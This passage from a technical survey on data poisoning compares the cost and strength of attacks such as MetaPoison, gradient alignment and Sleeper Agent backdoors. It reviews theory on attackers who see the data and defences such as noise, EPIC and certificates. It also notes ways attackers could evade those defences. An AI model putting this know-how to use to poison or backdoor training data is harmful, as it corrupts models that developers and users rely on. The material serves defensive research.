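Robustness can also require more computing time. *Witches' Brew* estimates that MetaPoison, which averages over 24 surrogates, needs as much computation on CIFAR-10 as 8,893 epochs of ordinary training. In each of 60 rounds, every surrogate takes two look-ahead steps and one clean step, each roughly equal to an epoch, and differentiating through the look-ahead doubles the computation. This gives 3 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 8,640 epochs. The paper adds 253 epochs for the staggered training of the surrogates beforehand, but this figure should be 276, which brings the total to 8,916.

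The paper estimates that its optimisation takes about one epoch, after training a single surrogate. That looks too low for the CIFAR-10 experiments. With 500 poisoned images, 250 steps and eight restarts, the attacker processes a million images, or 20 epochs. If we double this for the second derivatives and add 40 epochs to train the surrogate, the total is about 80. The saving is then still large, at roughly a factor of 110.

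Gradient alignment is faster than MetaPoison mostly because each alignment step uses only the poisoned images, while MetaPoison's look-ahead also uses the clean ones. This difference matters more as the dataset grows. For ImageNet, *Witches' Brew* estimates that MetaPoison would take over 500 days on one graphics processor, and reports less than four hours for gradient alignment, which can use a publicly available trained network as its surrogate.

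Huang and colleagues present MetaPoison's computing requirements more favourably. They count 5,760 forward and backward passes per poisoned image, compared with 12,000 for an earlier feature-collision attack, and report that 500 images take about six hours on one graphics processor. Both counts can be right, but at a poisoning rate of 1 percent, each poisoned image in MetaPoison's look-ahead comes with an average of 99 genuine ones, which a count per poisoned image leaves out.

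MetaPoison uses extra computation to estimate how its points act at many stages of training and when mixed with genuine data. Its objective needs this estimate to work on new victims at all, but the resulting attack was no stronger than gradient alignment at a single state.

Extra surrogates help more when they cover a difference that matters, such as the victim's architecture. The mixed group of surrogates that made the attack work on VGG11 in *Witches' Brew* had two models from each of three architectures. Compared with four ResNet-18 surrogates, it raised the average success rate over all three architectures from 33 to about 41 percent, but lowered the rate on ResNet-18 by six points. The trade-off would predict that loss, but with 100 trials per figure it could easily be chance. The mixed group also had two more surrogates, so architecture was not the only difference between the groups.

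### Whether robust points are always weaker

Now let z₀ be the best point at one particular state θ₀. At θ₀ it is at least as strong as z̄. On average over all the states, the order is reversed:

E[s(z₀, θ)] ≤ E[s(z̄, θ)]

This follows from the definition of z̄ as the point with the best average. A robust point is therefore weaker only if we measure strength at the state the other point was made for. In the two-weight example, a = 1 is weaker than a = 2 by one unit at (0, 0) but stronger by two units at (0, 1). A one-shot attacker doesn't know which of these states the victim will be in, so a = 1 is the stronger point on average.

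Both inequalities compare the best points that exist, but published attacks use approximate searches, so a robust method may find a better set than a narrow one even under the conditions the narrow method aimed for. Huang and colleagues saw something similar when 500 poisoned images taken from a set of 5,000 outperformed 500 crafted as a complete set. Some robustness also seems to arise without being designed for. In *Witches' Brew*, the attack succeeded in all five ImageNet runs when half the victim's training data, including poisoned images, was randomly removed, and in three of the five when 70 percent was removed.

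Data augmentation could provide a direct measurement of how much strength an attack loses by being robust, but *Witches' Brew* doesn't report the necessary result. It tested images crafted without augmentation both on victims that used augmentation and on victims that didn't, but it reports results for images crafted with augmentation only on victims that used it. If making the images robust to augmentation weakens them, the loss should appear on victims that didn't use it.

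The ensemble of eight surrogates may have lost attack strength, but this depends on whether its victims used augmentation. The printed table marks them as not using it. If that is correct, the ensemble did worse than the single surrogate, which never failed under those conditions. But the paper's claim that augmentation can replace the ensemble makes sense only if these victims did use augmentation. In that case, the ensemble did much better than the single surrogate, and the results show a gain from robustness.

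To isolate how much making an attack robust weakens it, a comparison must keep the poisoning rate, feasible set and amount of computation equal. The table shows how far published comparisons do this.

| Source | What the researchers compared | Poisoning rate | Feasible set | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Witches' Brew* | Gradient alignment and feature-matching objectives | Equal | Equal | Roughly equal |
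| *Witches' Brew* | Gradient alignment and MetaPoison | Equal | Different | Very different |
| Huang and colleagues | Surrogates with new and with fixed random starts | Equal | Equal | Roughly equal |
| Huang and colleagues | 500 images from a larger set and 500 crafted alone | Equal | Equal | Different |
| Souri and colleagues | Surrogates with and without retraining | Equal | Equal | Different |
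| Bouaziz and colleagues | Three feasible sets | Equal | Different by design | Not matched explicitly |
| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi | Optimised and random label flips | Equal | Equal | Different |

The comparison with MetaPoison is the least even. On a small convolutional network, gradient alignment succeeded in 86 percent of cases with a pixel limit of 32. The 35 percent reported for MetaPoison used a limit of 16, because it did worse at 32. MetaPoison could also shift colours as well as pixel values.

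The comparison of objectives is much better controlled, since only the quantity the attacker optimises changes. On the small convolutional network, an objective that surrounds the target's features with those of the poisoned images reached 79 percent, not clearly different from gradient alignment's 86 percent. On ResNet-18, it reached only 4 percent, compared with 90 percent for gradient alignment.

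Only the test of random starts varies the range of states while keeping all three quantities roughly equal. The more varied surrogates did modestly better, but the test measured success only on newly trained victims. A full test would craft one poison set at a single state and another over many states, using the same computation for each, then measure both sets at the single state and on new victims. Comparing them at the single state would show how much attack strength is lost by making the poison robust, and comparing them on new victims would show how much the attacker gains.

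## Does seeing the data first help an attacker? Results from theory

A one-shot attacker doesn't know the model state and may not know the rest of the training data either. Someone who posts poisoned images online may never see the genuine examples that will accompany them, while someone who poisons a public dataset can read all of it first. Theorists have studied how much seeing the data helps an attacker. Some proved that keeping the data secret gives little protection, and others that it can give a great deal.

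### Two adversaries and a coin

Of the two adversaries introduced in the first section, the *dataset-adaptive* one reads the learner's n examples before corrupting a small share of them, while the oblivious one can only alter the distribution slightly before the examples are drawn.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, mention a simple case in which the two adversaries differ completely. In a version with concrete numbers, the learner tosses a fair coin 10,000 times and answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. Without interference, this happens about 1 percent of the time. Each adversary can corrupt 1 percent of the tosses. The dataset-adaptive adversary counts the heads and changes at most 50 results to reach the nearest multiple of 100, so the learner always answers "yes". The oblivious adversary can only bias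 the coin, to at most 51 percent heads. The number of heads still varies with a standard deviation of about 50, so the learner still answers "yes" about 1 percent of the time.

The learner can remove this advantage by collecting more data than it needs. Say it collects a million tosses, lets the adversary change 10,000 of them, and then counts the heads in 10,000 tosses picked at random. The adversary can fix the exact number of heads in the million, but the number in the random sample again varies by about 50, and the chance of a "yes" is back to about 1 percent. Blanc and colleagues call this procedure the *subsampling filter*. The learner picks the sample after the adversary has finished, so it differs from the random subsets that attackers can use while crafting their points.

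### Learners that use only averages

Many learners don't need the filter, including *statistical query* algorithms. These use the data only through averages of quantities between −1 and 1, and they tolerate an error of up to τ in each average. The coin rule isn't a statistical query algorithm because it depends on the exact count.

Take one such average, and let T be the highest value an oblivious adversary could give it. Blanc and colleagues prove that, for most standard kinds of corruption, a dataset-adaptive adversary can push the sample average above T + τ/2 with a probability of at most

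exp(−τ²n/8)

With 10,000 examples and τ = 0.1, that is less than four in a million. Replacing one genuine example changes the highest average the adversary can reach by at most 2/n, so this maximum is nearly the same for every sample. Its mean over all samples is also at most T. The adversary therefore learns almost nothing useful from reading the sample.

Gradient descent on a whole dataset roughly fits this description, since each entry of the gradient is an average over the examples. But the theorem requires a number of examples proportional to the number of averages. Training a network with 1.6 million parameters, like the one Bouaziz and colleagues attacked, requires computing 1.6 million averages at every step. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the guarantee is of little use for deep networks.

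Blanc and colleagues proved that the filter works for any learner if the adversary can only add points. A learner that needs n examples has to collect on the order of n⁴ · log|X| / ε², where |X| is the number of possible examples and ε is the permitted difference in the probability of any outcome. They also proved that if any method can neutralise a dataset-adaptive adversary with m examples, the filter can do it with about m², for a fixed ε.

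### Why the number of possible examples matters

Blanc and colleagues showed that the factor log|X| is necessary by constructing a task in which the filter fails if the learner collects fewer than about n · log|X| / log²n examples.

The examples in this task are long random strings of bits, and the learner answers "yes" only if every string in its sample is unusually similar to another string in the sample. Two unrelated strings of 1,000 bits agree in about 500 places. An oblivious adversary can add any strings, but a newly drawn genuine string will not resemble any of them.

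A dataset-adaptive adversary sorts the genuine strings into groups and adds one string per group, setting each bit to the group's majority value in that place. In a group of three, the added string agrees with each member in about 750 places. In a larger group the resemblance is weaker, but the added string is a partner for more genuine strings, so a random part of the data is more likely to contain a partner for every string. When the strings are longer, even a weak resemblance can be distinguished from chance, so the adversary can use larger groups and the learner has to collect more data to escape the attack.

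### The equivalence theorem

In 2024, Blanc and Valiant extended the result from added points to every kind of corruption they considered, including deleted points, changed labels and arbitrary replacements. Let d be the number of forms a single point can take after the adversary has acted, counting the original. If the learner collects

m = C · n⁴ · (ln d)² / ε⁴

examples, for some constant C, and trains on n of them picked at random, then seeing the data changes the adversary's best chance of success by at most ε. The comparison is with an oblivious adversary who attacks the original learner on n examples.

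When the adversary can only delete points, or flip labels between two classes, d is 2 and the number of possible examples no longer matters. d is much larger when the adversary can alter images. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can shift by up to 8 in either direction, each value has 17 possible settings. d is then 17^3,072, so ln d is about 8,700 and its square is about 76 million.

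Blanc and Valiant show that the theorem can't be proved by finding, for each dataset-adaptive attack, one oblivious attack that produces the same random subsamples. Suppose the adversary may change half of a set of fair coin tosses, and makes every toss match whichever side came up more often. A random pair of tosses is then two heads or two tails, with equal probability. No single biased coin produces such pairs, but an oblivious adversary who chooses at random between a two-headed and a two-tailed coin does.

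They prove that, after subsampling, any dataset-adaptive attack is within ε of a random choice among oblivious attacks. A random choice can't do better on average than its best option, so some single oblivious attack does almost as well as the dataset-adaptive one.

The proof constructs the random choice by revealing k of the corrupted points. In the coin example, one revealed toss determines all the others. In general, once k is about n² · ln d / ε², n further points picked at random behave almost like independent draws from a single distribution. This distribution must also be one that an oblivious adversary could have produced. Revealing more points makes that less likely, and the resulting error is roughly n · √(k · ln d / m). This error falls below ε when m is about n² · k · ln d / ε², and substituting the value of k gives the formula above.

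The theorem also covers adversaries with a partial view, such as one who corrupts points as they arrive and knows only the earlier ones.

### How much more data the learner needs

For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10¹⁶ examples before we include (ln d)² and the constant. This is an upper limit, and the learner may need far fewer. But Blanc and Valiant also show that some increase is unavoidable.

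Their learner has to estimate how many equally likely values a distribution contains, which it can do by counting repeats in a sample. With a million values, a sample of 10,000 contains about 50 matching pairs. A dataset-adaptive adversary who may delete 1 percent of the sample, or 100 points, can remove one point from each pair, making the number of values look far larger than it is. An oblivious adversary doesn't know which values will repeat, and excluding 1 percent of the values in advance hardly changes the number of pairs. The pairs outnumber the adaptive adversary's deletions only in samples of more than about 20,000.

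In two further comparisons in the table, the adversary adds points. The first comes from *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) and the last from *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025). The figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Task | Examples needed if the adversary is oblivious | Examples needed if it sees the sample |
|---|---|---|
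| Testing whether normally distributed data have a mean of zero | n | At least n^(4/3) |
| Estimating the number of equally likely values, s | √s | s |
| Learning a certain class of distributions over infinitely many values | A finite number | No finite number is enough |

The requirement grows from n to n² in the second row, so the exponent in a general theorem must be at least 2. Blanc and Valiant have shown that 4 is enough. The last row doesn't contradict their theorem, because d is infinite there and the formula gives no finite sample size.

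### When keeping the data secret helps

Deng and colleagues studied a learner with a fixed amount of data. Its task is *feature selection*, for example finding the few genes that influence a disease among thousands that don't. The learner uses the Lasso, a form of linear regression that minimises

|Y − Xθ|² + 2λ · Σ|θᵢ|

Here X holds the features of each example, Y holds the outcomes, and θ holds one weight per feature. λ sets the size of the penalty, which makes most weights exactly zero, and the learner selects the features with nonzero weights. The attacker wins if adding k poisoned examples changes the selection. The data-aware attacker sees the genuine examples before choosing the poisoned ones, unlike the oblivious attacker.

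An irrelevant feature stays out of the model as long as αᵢ, the inner product of its column with the model's errors, lies between −λ and λ. A poisoned example with a 1 for that feature, 0 for all others and an outcome of 1 raises αᵢ by one, so λ − αᵢ such examples bring the feature into the model. (If αᵢ is negative, using an outcome of −1 takes fewer examples.) By chance, some irrelevant features already have an αᵢ close to λ or −λ. The data-aware attacker can look for the closest one, but the oblivious attacker has to guess which it is.

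A simplified case shows roughly how much seeing the data first helps. It has 300 examples with 500,000 random features and an outcome that is pure noise, all with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty rule that Deng and colleagues used sets λ at about 125. The values of αᵢ have a standard deviation of about 17, and the largest is about 83 in absolute value. An attacker who sees the data needs just over 40 poisoned examples, while one who picks a feature blindly and always uses an outcome of 1 needs about 125 on average.

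This gap depends on which poisoned examples the attacker is allowed to use. Deng and colleagues require the absolute values in each poisoned example to add up to no more than 1. Without that limit, an attacker could push all the features at once by putting a 1 in every column, and wouldn't need to know which feature was vulnerable.

In their theorem, both attackers get the same number of poisoned examples, k. For any k and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂, there is a feature-selection problem in which no oblivious attacker wins with probability above ε₁, but a data-aware attacker wins with probability at least ε₂. The proof widens the gap by adding irrelevant features. Each has the same small chance of being vulnerable, so with enough of them at least one probably is, but an oblivious attacker is no more likely to guess a vulnerable one.

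In their experiments, Deng and colleagues instead measured how many poisoned examples an attacker needed to get its chosen feature selected. The attacker saw between 0 and 100 percent of the genuine examples and chose the feature that looked most vulnerable. On synthetic data with 300 examples and 500,000 features, an attacker who saw nothing needed far more poisoned examples than one who saw everything. Results were similar on two medical datasets, one covering 187 smokers and nearly 20,000 genes and the other 171 patients and 5,748 genes. In both, even half the data was not enough to identify the most vulnerable feature. Partial knowledge helped more on MNIST, where each pixel was a feature, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the lower noise.

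Their second theorem is weaker evidence that keeping the data secret helps. It concerns a learner that looks for a straight line separating two classes of points. With a share ε of poisoned points, a data-aware attacker can raise the error in proportion to ε, but an oblivious one only in proportion to ε². The evidence is weaker because the oblivious attacker doesn't know where the true line lies, so it knows neither the distribution nor the sample. In the accompanying experiment, the formula for the data-aware attack uses the true line and ε but none of the sampled points, so an attacker who knew the line could have carried out the attack without seeing the data.

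### Why both results can be true

Deng and colleagues keep the learner and the size of the dataset fixed, but the equivalence theorem allows the learner to collect much more data and train on a random part of it. Blanc and colleagues point out that their result for added points would protect the Lasso in this way. In the example with 300 rows, a feature is vulnerable because of chance patterns in those rows. If the learner picks 300 rows at random from a vast collection, which feature is vulnerable depends on the pick, so an attacker can't identify it by studying the whole collection.

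This remedy isn't available to someone studying 187 smokers, because n⁴ alone would be more than a billion smokers. A learner with that much data would also lose a lot by training on a tiny part of it. Deng and colleagues conclude that protection against poisoning is a new reason to keep training data private, which suits a learner with scarce data. Blanc and Valiant's conclusion that privacy adds little robustness suits a learner that can do without most of the data it collects.

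The papers also differ on how an oblivious adversary can delete data. In Deng and colleagues' version, the adversary chooses positions in the dataset without knowing what they contain, so deleting 10 percent leaves a slightly smaller random sample and does almost no harm. Blanc and Valiant let it choose a kind of example in advance, such as every point close to the boundary between two classes. Such deletions can do real damage, so a dataset-adaptive adversary gains much less from seeing the data first.

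Equivalence doesn't make a learner safe, because the filter does nothing to stop an oblivious adversary that can already defeat the learner. The 250 backdoor documents described earlier didn't depend on the rest of the training data, so hiding that data from the attacker would not have defended against them.

### An attacker who is still active during training

All these theorems assume that the adversary finishes before the learner makes its random selection. Within that limit, they cover a wide range of attacks. For example, the feedback that the shop from the first section stores for later training might include points that an attacker crafted in response to earlier model states. Those points are one way of corrupting the stored data, so the equivalence theorem applies if the shop trains on a small enough random part of that data and the genuine feedback consists of independent draws.

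The protection fails if the attacker can respond while the learner is using its selection. Suppose the learner counts the heads in its 10,000 randomly picked coin tosses one toss at a time, and the attacker watches the count and controls the last 100 tosses. Whatever the count is after 9,900 tosses, adding between 0 and 99 heads will make it a multiple of 100, so the attacker always wins while still corrupting only 1 percent of the tosses.

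For a state-adaptive attacker, θ plays the role of the running count because it reflects the examples the model has already used. Blanc and colleagues call this a notably different notion of adaptivity and do not study it. A guarantee against such an attacker has to limit what the attacker can do as the parameters change. Certificates designed for attackers who react during training take this approach.

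## Defences that use randomness, selection and proof

A learner that trains on a live stream can remove much of a state-adaptive attacker's advantage by storing new examples in a buffer and training on them later in random order. The model then trains on the poisoned points when it is in states they weren't designed for, as in the earlier online shop example.

How well shuffling works depends on the size of the buffer. The accumulative attack by Pang and colleagues works only if all 100 images in its trigger batch reach the model together, after the attack has prepared the model. A shuffled buffer of ten batches would leave about ten trigger images in each batch, and a buffer of 100 batches would leave about one. But the preparation can take 1,000 steps. If the attacker controls the whole stream during that time, even the larger buffer contains only poison for most of the attack, so shuffling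 reorders the poison without diluting it.

Waiting also makes the model learn from new data late, and the attacker can adapt to the delay. An attacker who still sees the model's current state can train a copy from that state and craft points for the states the copy passes through. If the delay is short, the attacker has only a narrow range of states to cover. Waiting should also do little against poison that wasn't crafted for a particular state, such as the 250 backdoor documents. All of this is inferred from how the attacks work, because the only defences Pang and colleagues considered were anomaly detection and gradient clipping. A direct test would replay a recorded attack through buffers of different lengths.

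### Random changes to the images

The learner can also change the images at random each time it trains on them. Random crops and flips stop most *Witches' Brew* attacks, but an attacker who also applies crops and flips while crafting the poison regains most of the lost success.

The attacker regains so much because crops and flips produce few distinct versions of an image. A common recipe shifts a small picture by up to four pixels in each direction and mirrors it half the time, which gives 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 versions. Over 250 crafting steps, the attacker can try each image in most of these versions. Many are also nearly alike, so an image that works in some versions will probably work in the others.

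Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, proposed a random change that they consider harder to anticipate. They argue that an attacker limited to small pixel changes has to exploit places where the loss changes sharply from one picture to a nearly identical one. A further small change can then move the poisoned image out of the place where its gradient matched the target's. Their defence adds two kinds of noise to every training image:

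- *Friendly noise* is fixed for each image. After five epochs, the learner looks for a large change ε that barely affects the model's prediction f, by minimising D(f(x + ε), f(x)) − λ·|ε|. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. No pixel value may change by more than 16.
- *Random noise* is new in every training iteration. In the Bernoulli version, each pixel value goes up or down by 16 at random.

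The tests used 20 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, made with the gradient-alignment method from *Witches' Brew*. Without a defence, 75 percent of the attacks succeeded and the model's test accuracy was 93.50 percent. With friendly and Bernoulli noise together, no attack succeeded and accuracy was 91.52 percent. Random noise alone, at twice the strength, stopped at least 19 of the 20 attacks. Gaussian and Bernoulli noise lowered accuracy to about 89 percent, but uniform noise stopped every attack and left accuracy at 91.61 percent. These results don't show that friendly noise is always necessary.

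The defence was weaker against other attacks. Sleeper Agent, the hidden-trigger backdoor, still worked on 21.52 percent of patched images, down from 83.48 percent. Bullseye Polytope, a relative of feature collision, succeeded in 35 percent of attacks when the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network. Accuracy in that setting fell from 92.13 to 79.35 percent.

Liu and colleagues expect informed attackers to struggle because Bernoulli noise on p pixels has 2ᵖ possible patterns, and the learner keeps drawing new ones. That can't be the whole reason, because an attacker can average over random draws without trying every pattern, and the error of that average depends on how much the results vary, not on how many patterns exist. Their observation about sharp losses suggests a better reason. If the noise is as large as the attacker's own pixel changes, few permitted images may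 work well on average, however long the attacker searches.

Liu and colleagues tested their defence against an adaptive version of Sleeper Agent that added random Bernoulli noise while crafting the poisons, and a second version that also added friendly noise from earlier runs. Success against the defended model rose from 21.52 percent to 31.05 percent with the first version and 30.50 percent with the second. Each figure has a margin of 8 to 10 points, so the rise could be chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that the adaptive attacks fail, but the results are also consistent with a considerable gain. An attack that averages over many noise samples at each step would be a harder test.

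### Dropping isolated examples

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, tried to remove the harmful images during training. They looked for the smallest group of poisoned images that was enough for an attack to succeed. This group made up about 8 percent of the 500 poisoned images they examined when the network was trained from scratch, and around 90 percent when the victim retrained only the last layer.

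These effective images have a weakness. Each starts as a different picture, and during training its gradient moves away from those of its class towards the target's gradient. The images take different routes, so after a few epochs their gradients resemble neither those of their class nor each other. The defence, EPIC, removes such images as follows:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
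2. In each class, choose a set of *medoids*, examples whose gradients best represent the gradients around them. Together they make up 10 to 30 percent of the data.
3. Assign every other example to the medoid with the closest gradient.
4. Drop each medoid to which no other example belongs, then repeat from step 2 every few epochs.

To save time, EPIC compares gradients only at the network's last layer. Dropping the examples with the highest loss or lowest confidence worked worse, because it removed more clean images and missed many of the effective poisoned ones.

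Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on 100 poisoned datasets with a pixel limit of 8, training for 200 epochs. With medoids at 10 percent of the data, the success rate of gradient alignment fell from 45 to 2.3 percent, and accuracy fell from 94.95 to 92.50 percent. With medoids at 30 percent, the success rate was 0.7 percent and accuracy was 87.05 percent. They report that training in the 10 percent setting took 110 minutes with EPIC and 78 without, though they describe the extra time as close to nothing.

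With EPIC, the training loss provably falls almost as it would on the full data, provided that the dropped examples contribute little to the total gradient. This guarantee covers the model's general performance but doesn't ensure that EPIC removes the poison.

An informed attacker would try to keep the poisoned gradients close together. Little Is Enough passed the Multi-Krum filter in a similar way, by staying near the genuine gradients. Against EPIC, the poisoned gradients have to stay close together throughout training, at model states the attacker can't see. Yang and colleagues argue that this would make crafting the poison prohibitively difficult and possibly weaken it, but they don't test such an attack. They leave the choice of better starting images to future work. Exact copies of one poisoned image would be a simple test, because they have the same gradient at every model state, though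 a developer can remove duplicates before training.

### Poisoning one's own model during training

Unlike a one-shot attacker, the defender knows the model's state at every training step. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) used this advantage in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* to adapt *adversarial training*, in which a model trains on attacks against itself. At each step, the learner randomly splits the batch into images to poison, which make up a share s on average, and images that serve as stand-in targets. It alters the first group so that training on it would make the model misclassify the targets, then trains on both groups with their correct labels.

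The learner crafts this poison against the model's exact current state, so five optimisation steps are enough, compared with 250 in *Witches' Brew*. In effect, the learner runs a weak state-adaptive attack on its own model and trains the model to resist it. Geiping and colleagues plotted the defended models' features and found that poisoned images close to the target no longer caused the models to misclassify it. The models instead assigned those images to the target's class, as if they were mislabelled.

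The defence also changes the path of training, so a surrogate that the attacker trained normally passes through different states from the defended model. Geiping and colleagues note that almost any change in the training procedure, such as a new learning rate, would have a similar effect. A defence can therefore look strong only because the attacker prepared for a different procedure. They found that the attacker does best by retraining the surrogate with the same defence and settings. They also tried applying the defence while crafting the poison, but this made the search too difficult and weakened the attack.

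Their attacks were adaptive in this sense wherever possible. With s = 0.75, the success rate of gradient alignment fell from 90 percent to zero, though zero successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent. The success rate of MetaPoison fell from 69.5 to 10 percent. A hidden-trigger backdoor was harder to stop, and its success rate fell from 55.59 to 24.78 percent.

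Protection against visible backdoor patches depended on the kind of patch the defence used in training. Training with random noisy patches lowered the success rate of a noisy trigger from 69.89 to 29.77 percent, but that of a small logo only from 79.68 to 66.06 percent. Patches cut from other training images lowered both to about 26 percent. Optimising the defence's patches took about six hours and barely helped.

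Liu and colleagues compared several defences on their 20 gradient-alignment attacks. The same three researchers had designed EPIC, so the comparison isn't independent.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 93.50% | not given |
| Adversarial training, s = 0.25 | 15% | 93.27% | 2 h 39 min |
| Adversarial training, s = 0.75 | 0% | 91.29% | 4 h 30 min |
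| EPIC, medoids at 10% of the data | 0% | 90.04% | 48 min |
| Friendly and Bernoulli noise | 0% | 91.52% | 37 min |
| Differentially private training | 5% | 75.70% | 38 min |

One success in 20 is 5 percent, so the last four rows don't differ reliably in how many attacks they stop, though they do differ in accuracy and time. All these tests date from 2021 and 2022 and use small image classifiers. They don't cover later attacks such as the sharpness-aware method of 2023 or the full look-ahead of 2025. The sharpness-aware attack makes poison less sensitive to changes in the parameters, whereas friendly noise changes the pixels, so we can't infer from either result how well friendly noise would stop that attack.

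### Detecting points made for the current state

For streams, the detection method from *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, mentioned earlier, compares the current model's prediction for an example with that of a version from k epochs before:

D(f(x; θₜ₋ₖ), f(x; θₜ))

In a ResNet, this value averaged 0.73 for poisoned images and 0.43 for clean ones with a version from four epochs earlier. With a version from 28 epochs earlier, the averages were 4.02 and 0.73. The choice of version matters, because in a VGG-11 network poisoned images had the lower value at four epochs (0.33 against 0.52) and became clearly higher only at 28.

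One defence compares the current model's predictions for each new image with those of a fixed old version. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the learner alters the image in small steps that lower its loss, stopping once the difference is below the threshold. The threshold rises with each batch because normal training also moves the model away from the old version.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, starting from 86.3. The first column gives accuracy after 100 clean batches, which shows how much a defence harms accuracy when there is no attack. The last two columns are for an accumulative attack.

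| Defence | Clean batches only | After the accumulative phase | After the trigger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 75.7 | 50.4 |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2 | 79.7 | 75.1 |
| Correcting every image | 77.2 | 80.1 | 75.3 |
| Correcting suspicious images | 84.7 | 81.2 | 77.3 |

Correcting only selected images avoids most of the damage that indiscriminate correction does to clean training. Its advantage over gradient clipping is smaller, about two points after the trigger batch, and clipping doesn't require an old model. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the three defences ended within half a point of each other.

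An informed attacker can include the old model when crafting the poison and keep the difference small. As the researchers tightened this constraint, the drop caused by the trigger batch shrank from 30.04 points without it to 20.97, 11.12 and finally 5.43 points. Evading this kind of detection therefore weakens the attack considerably. But the victims in this test had no defence, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining harm would get past the detector.

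### A bound on a reacting attacker

The defences so far have succeeded or failed against particular attacks. The certificate by Bose and colleagues instead limits what any state-adaptive attacker can achieve. Written as a formula, the bound described earlier is

long-run average of A(θₜ) ≤ max { A(θ) + E[h(θ′)] − h(θ) }

Here θ′ is the state after one update from θ, and h is any function the defender chooses.

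A small example shows how close the bound can come to a real attack. A learner estimates an average by moving 1 percent of the way towards each new value. Genuine values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each value has a 1 percent chance of coming from the attacker, who may pick any number between −10 and 10 and wants a large squared error. With h(θ) = 100θ², the expression in brackets is at most

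−0.99θ² + 0.198θ + 0.0199

for positive θ, and the same with the sign of θ reversed for negative θ. Its maximum is 0.0298. An attacker who always submits 10 achieves an average squared error of about 0.020, so even the cleverest reacting attacker can do at most about 50 percent better than this very simple one.

The certificate already allows for an attacker who knows everything, but its other assumptions leave gaps. It assumes that poisoned points arrive at random with a fixed probability, which excludes an attacker who controls the stream for a long unbroken stretch, as in the accumulative attack. It also bounds only a long-run average, and a sudden collapse that the learner soon repairs could have little effect on that average even though users would notice it.

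Computing the certificate also requires the distribution of the genuine data, which a learner on a stream rarely knows in advance. Bose and colleagues therefore tuned the learner's settings on related tasks. For a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, they chose the learning rate and regulariser strength using other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9. They tested poisoning levels from 1 to 5 percent, with attackers who flipped labels or followed the gradient at the current state. The loss under attack always stayed below the certificate. They also ran experiments on clothing images, CIFAR-10, and a model that scores the helpfulness of a chatbot's answers.

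All these models are linear. The helpfulness model uses features from BERT, a pretrained language network, but the certificate covers only the linear scorer on top of it.

The proposed defence for estimating an average in 20 dimensions adds random noise to every update. Bose and colleagues report much lower error with this noise than without it. This is puzzling because the noise can only raise the bound in their formula. In the small example, noise with a variance of 1 would raise the bound by 0.01.

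### Exact answers for one fixed order

A bound can be much higher than the worst harm any attacker could do. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* closes this gap for very small models. The researchers write the permitted changes to the data, every step of training and the final test as one optimisation problem, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each feasible solution the solver finds is a working attack, and each relaxation gives an upper limit on the harm. If an attack's harm equals that limit, the attack is provably the best possible.

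The calculation assumes fixed starting weights and a fixed data order. An attacker can then calculate every model state beforehand, as Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker could, so the certificate covers both one-shot and state-adaptive attackers. It doesn't cover an attacker who replaces examples between epochs, because the calculation also assumes that each poisoned example stays the same from one epoch to the next.

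Fixing the order also means that the certificate doesn't account for any protection from shuffling, and it holds for only one random seed. One of the datasets has 80 training examples in batches of 20. For a single epoch, they can be divided into four successive batches in roughly 10⁴⁵ ways, so certifying every order separately is infeasible.

Even with one training order, the method works only on very small problems. The experiments use single linear layers with at most ten input features, and datasets of 80 to 320 training examples. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, the solver found the provably worst attack within an hour for up to five flipped labels. With six or more, it gave only an upper limit on the harm an attack could do. Still, earlier methods that bound each training step separately gave no guarantees in these experiments.

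### Checking each task against the one before

Hu and Duan propose two defences for a learner that trains on one task after another. Both limit how far each task moves the parameters. One is for attacks of unlimited size that affect only a fixed number of tasks. The learner looks for suspicious tasks and rejects them by leaving the parameters unchanged.

A large update may come from a poisoned task or from a clean one that is correcting earlier damage, so the size of an update isn't enough to identify a poisoned task. Hu and Duan therefore combine the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them.

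With a single parameter, this is easy to follow. Suppose the learner moves halfway from its current value to the best value for each new task. That best value is 0 for clean tasks, but an earlier attack has left the parameter at 10. A clean task moves it by −5, to 5, and another clean task would move it by −2.5. If the second task is instead poisoned and has a best value of 10, it moves the parameter by +2.5. Both possible second updates have the same size. The detection score is

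|latest update − ½ · previous update| / ½

which is 0 in the clean case and 10 in the poisoned one. In this simple setting, the score is exactly the distance between the best values of the two tasks. It can reveal that something is wrong with one of the two, but not with which.

An attacker can respond by poisoning a constant share of all tasks, or by making small changes that average to zero. Hu and Duan's other defence handles the small changes, if they are bounded, by limiting movement in the directions most sensitive to poisoned features. Their impossibility result, mentioned earlier, applies to poisoning a constant share of tasks if the attacker can also shift the data systematically.

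In principle, the theory also covers nonlinear models, but its approximations are most accurate when a large network stays close to its starting parameters. The exact detection score also requires matrices of second derivatives. For a network with 1.6 million parameters, like the one in the gradient-inversion experiments, each matrix would have about 2.6 trillion entries, so a learner training a network of that size would have to approximate them.
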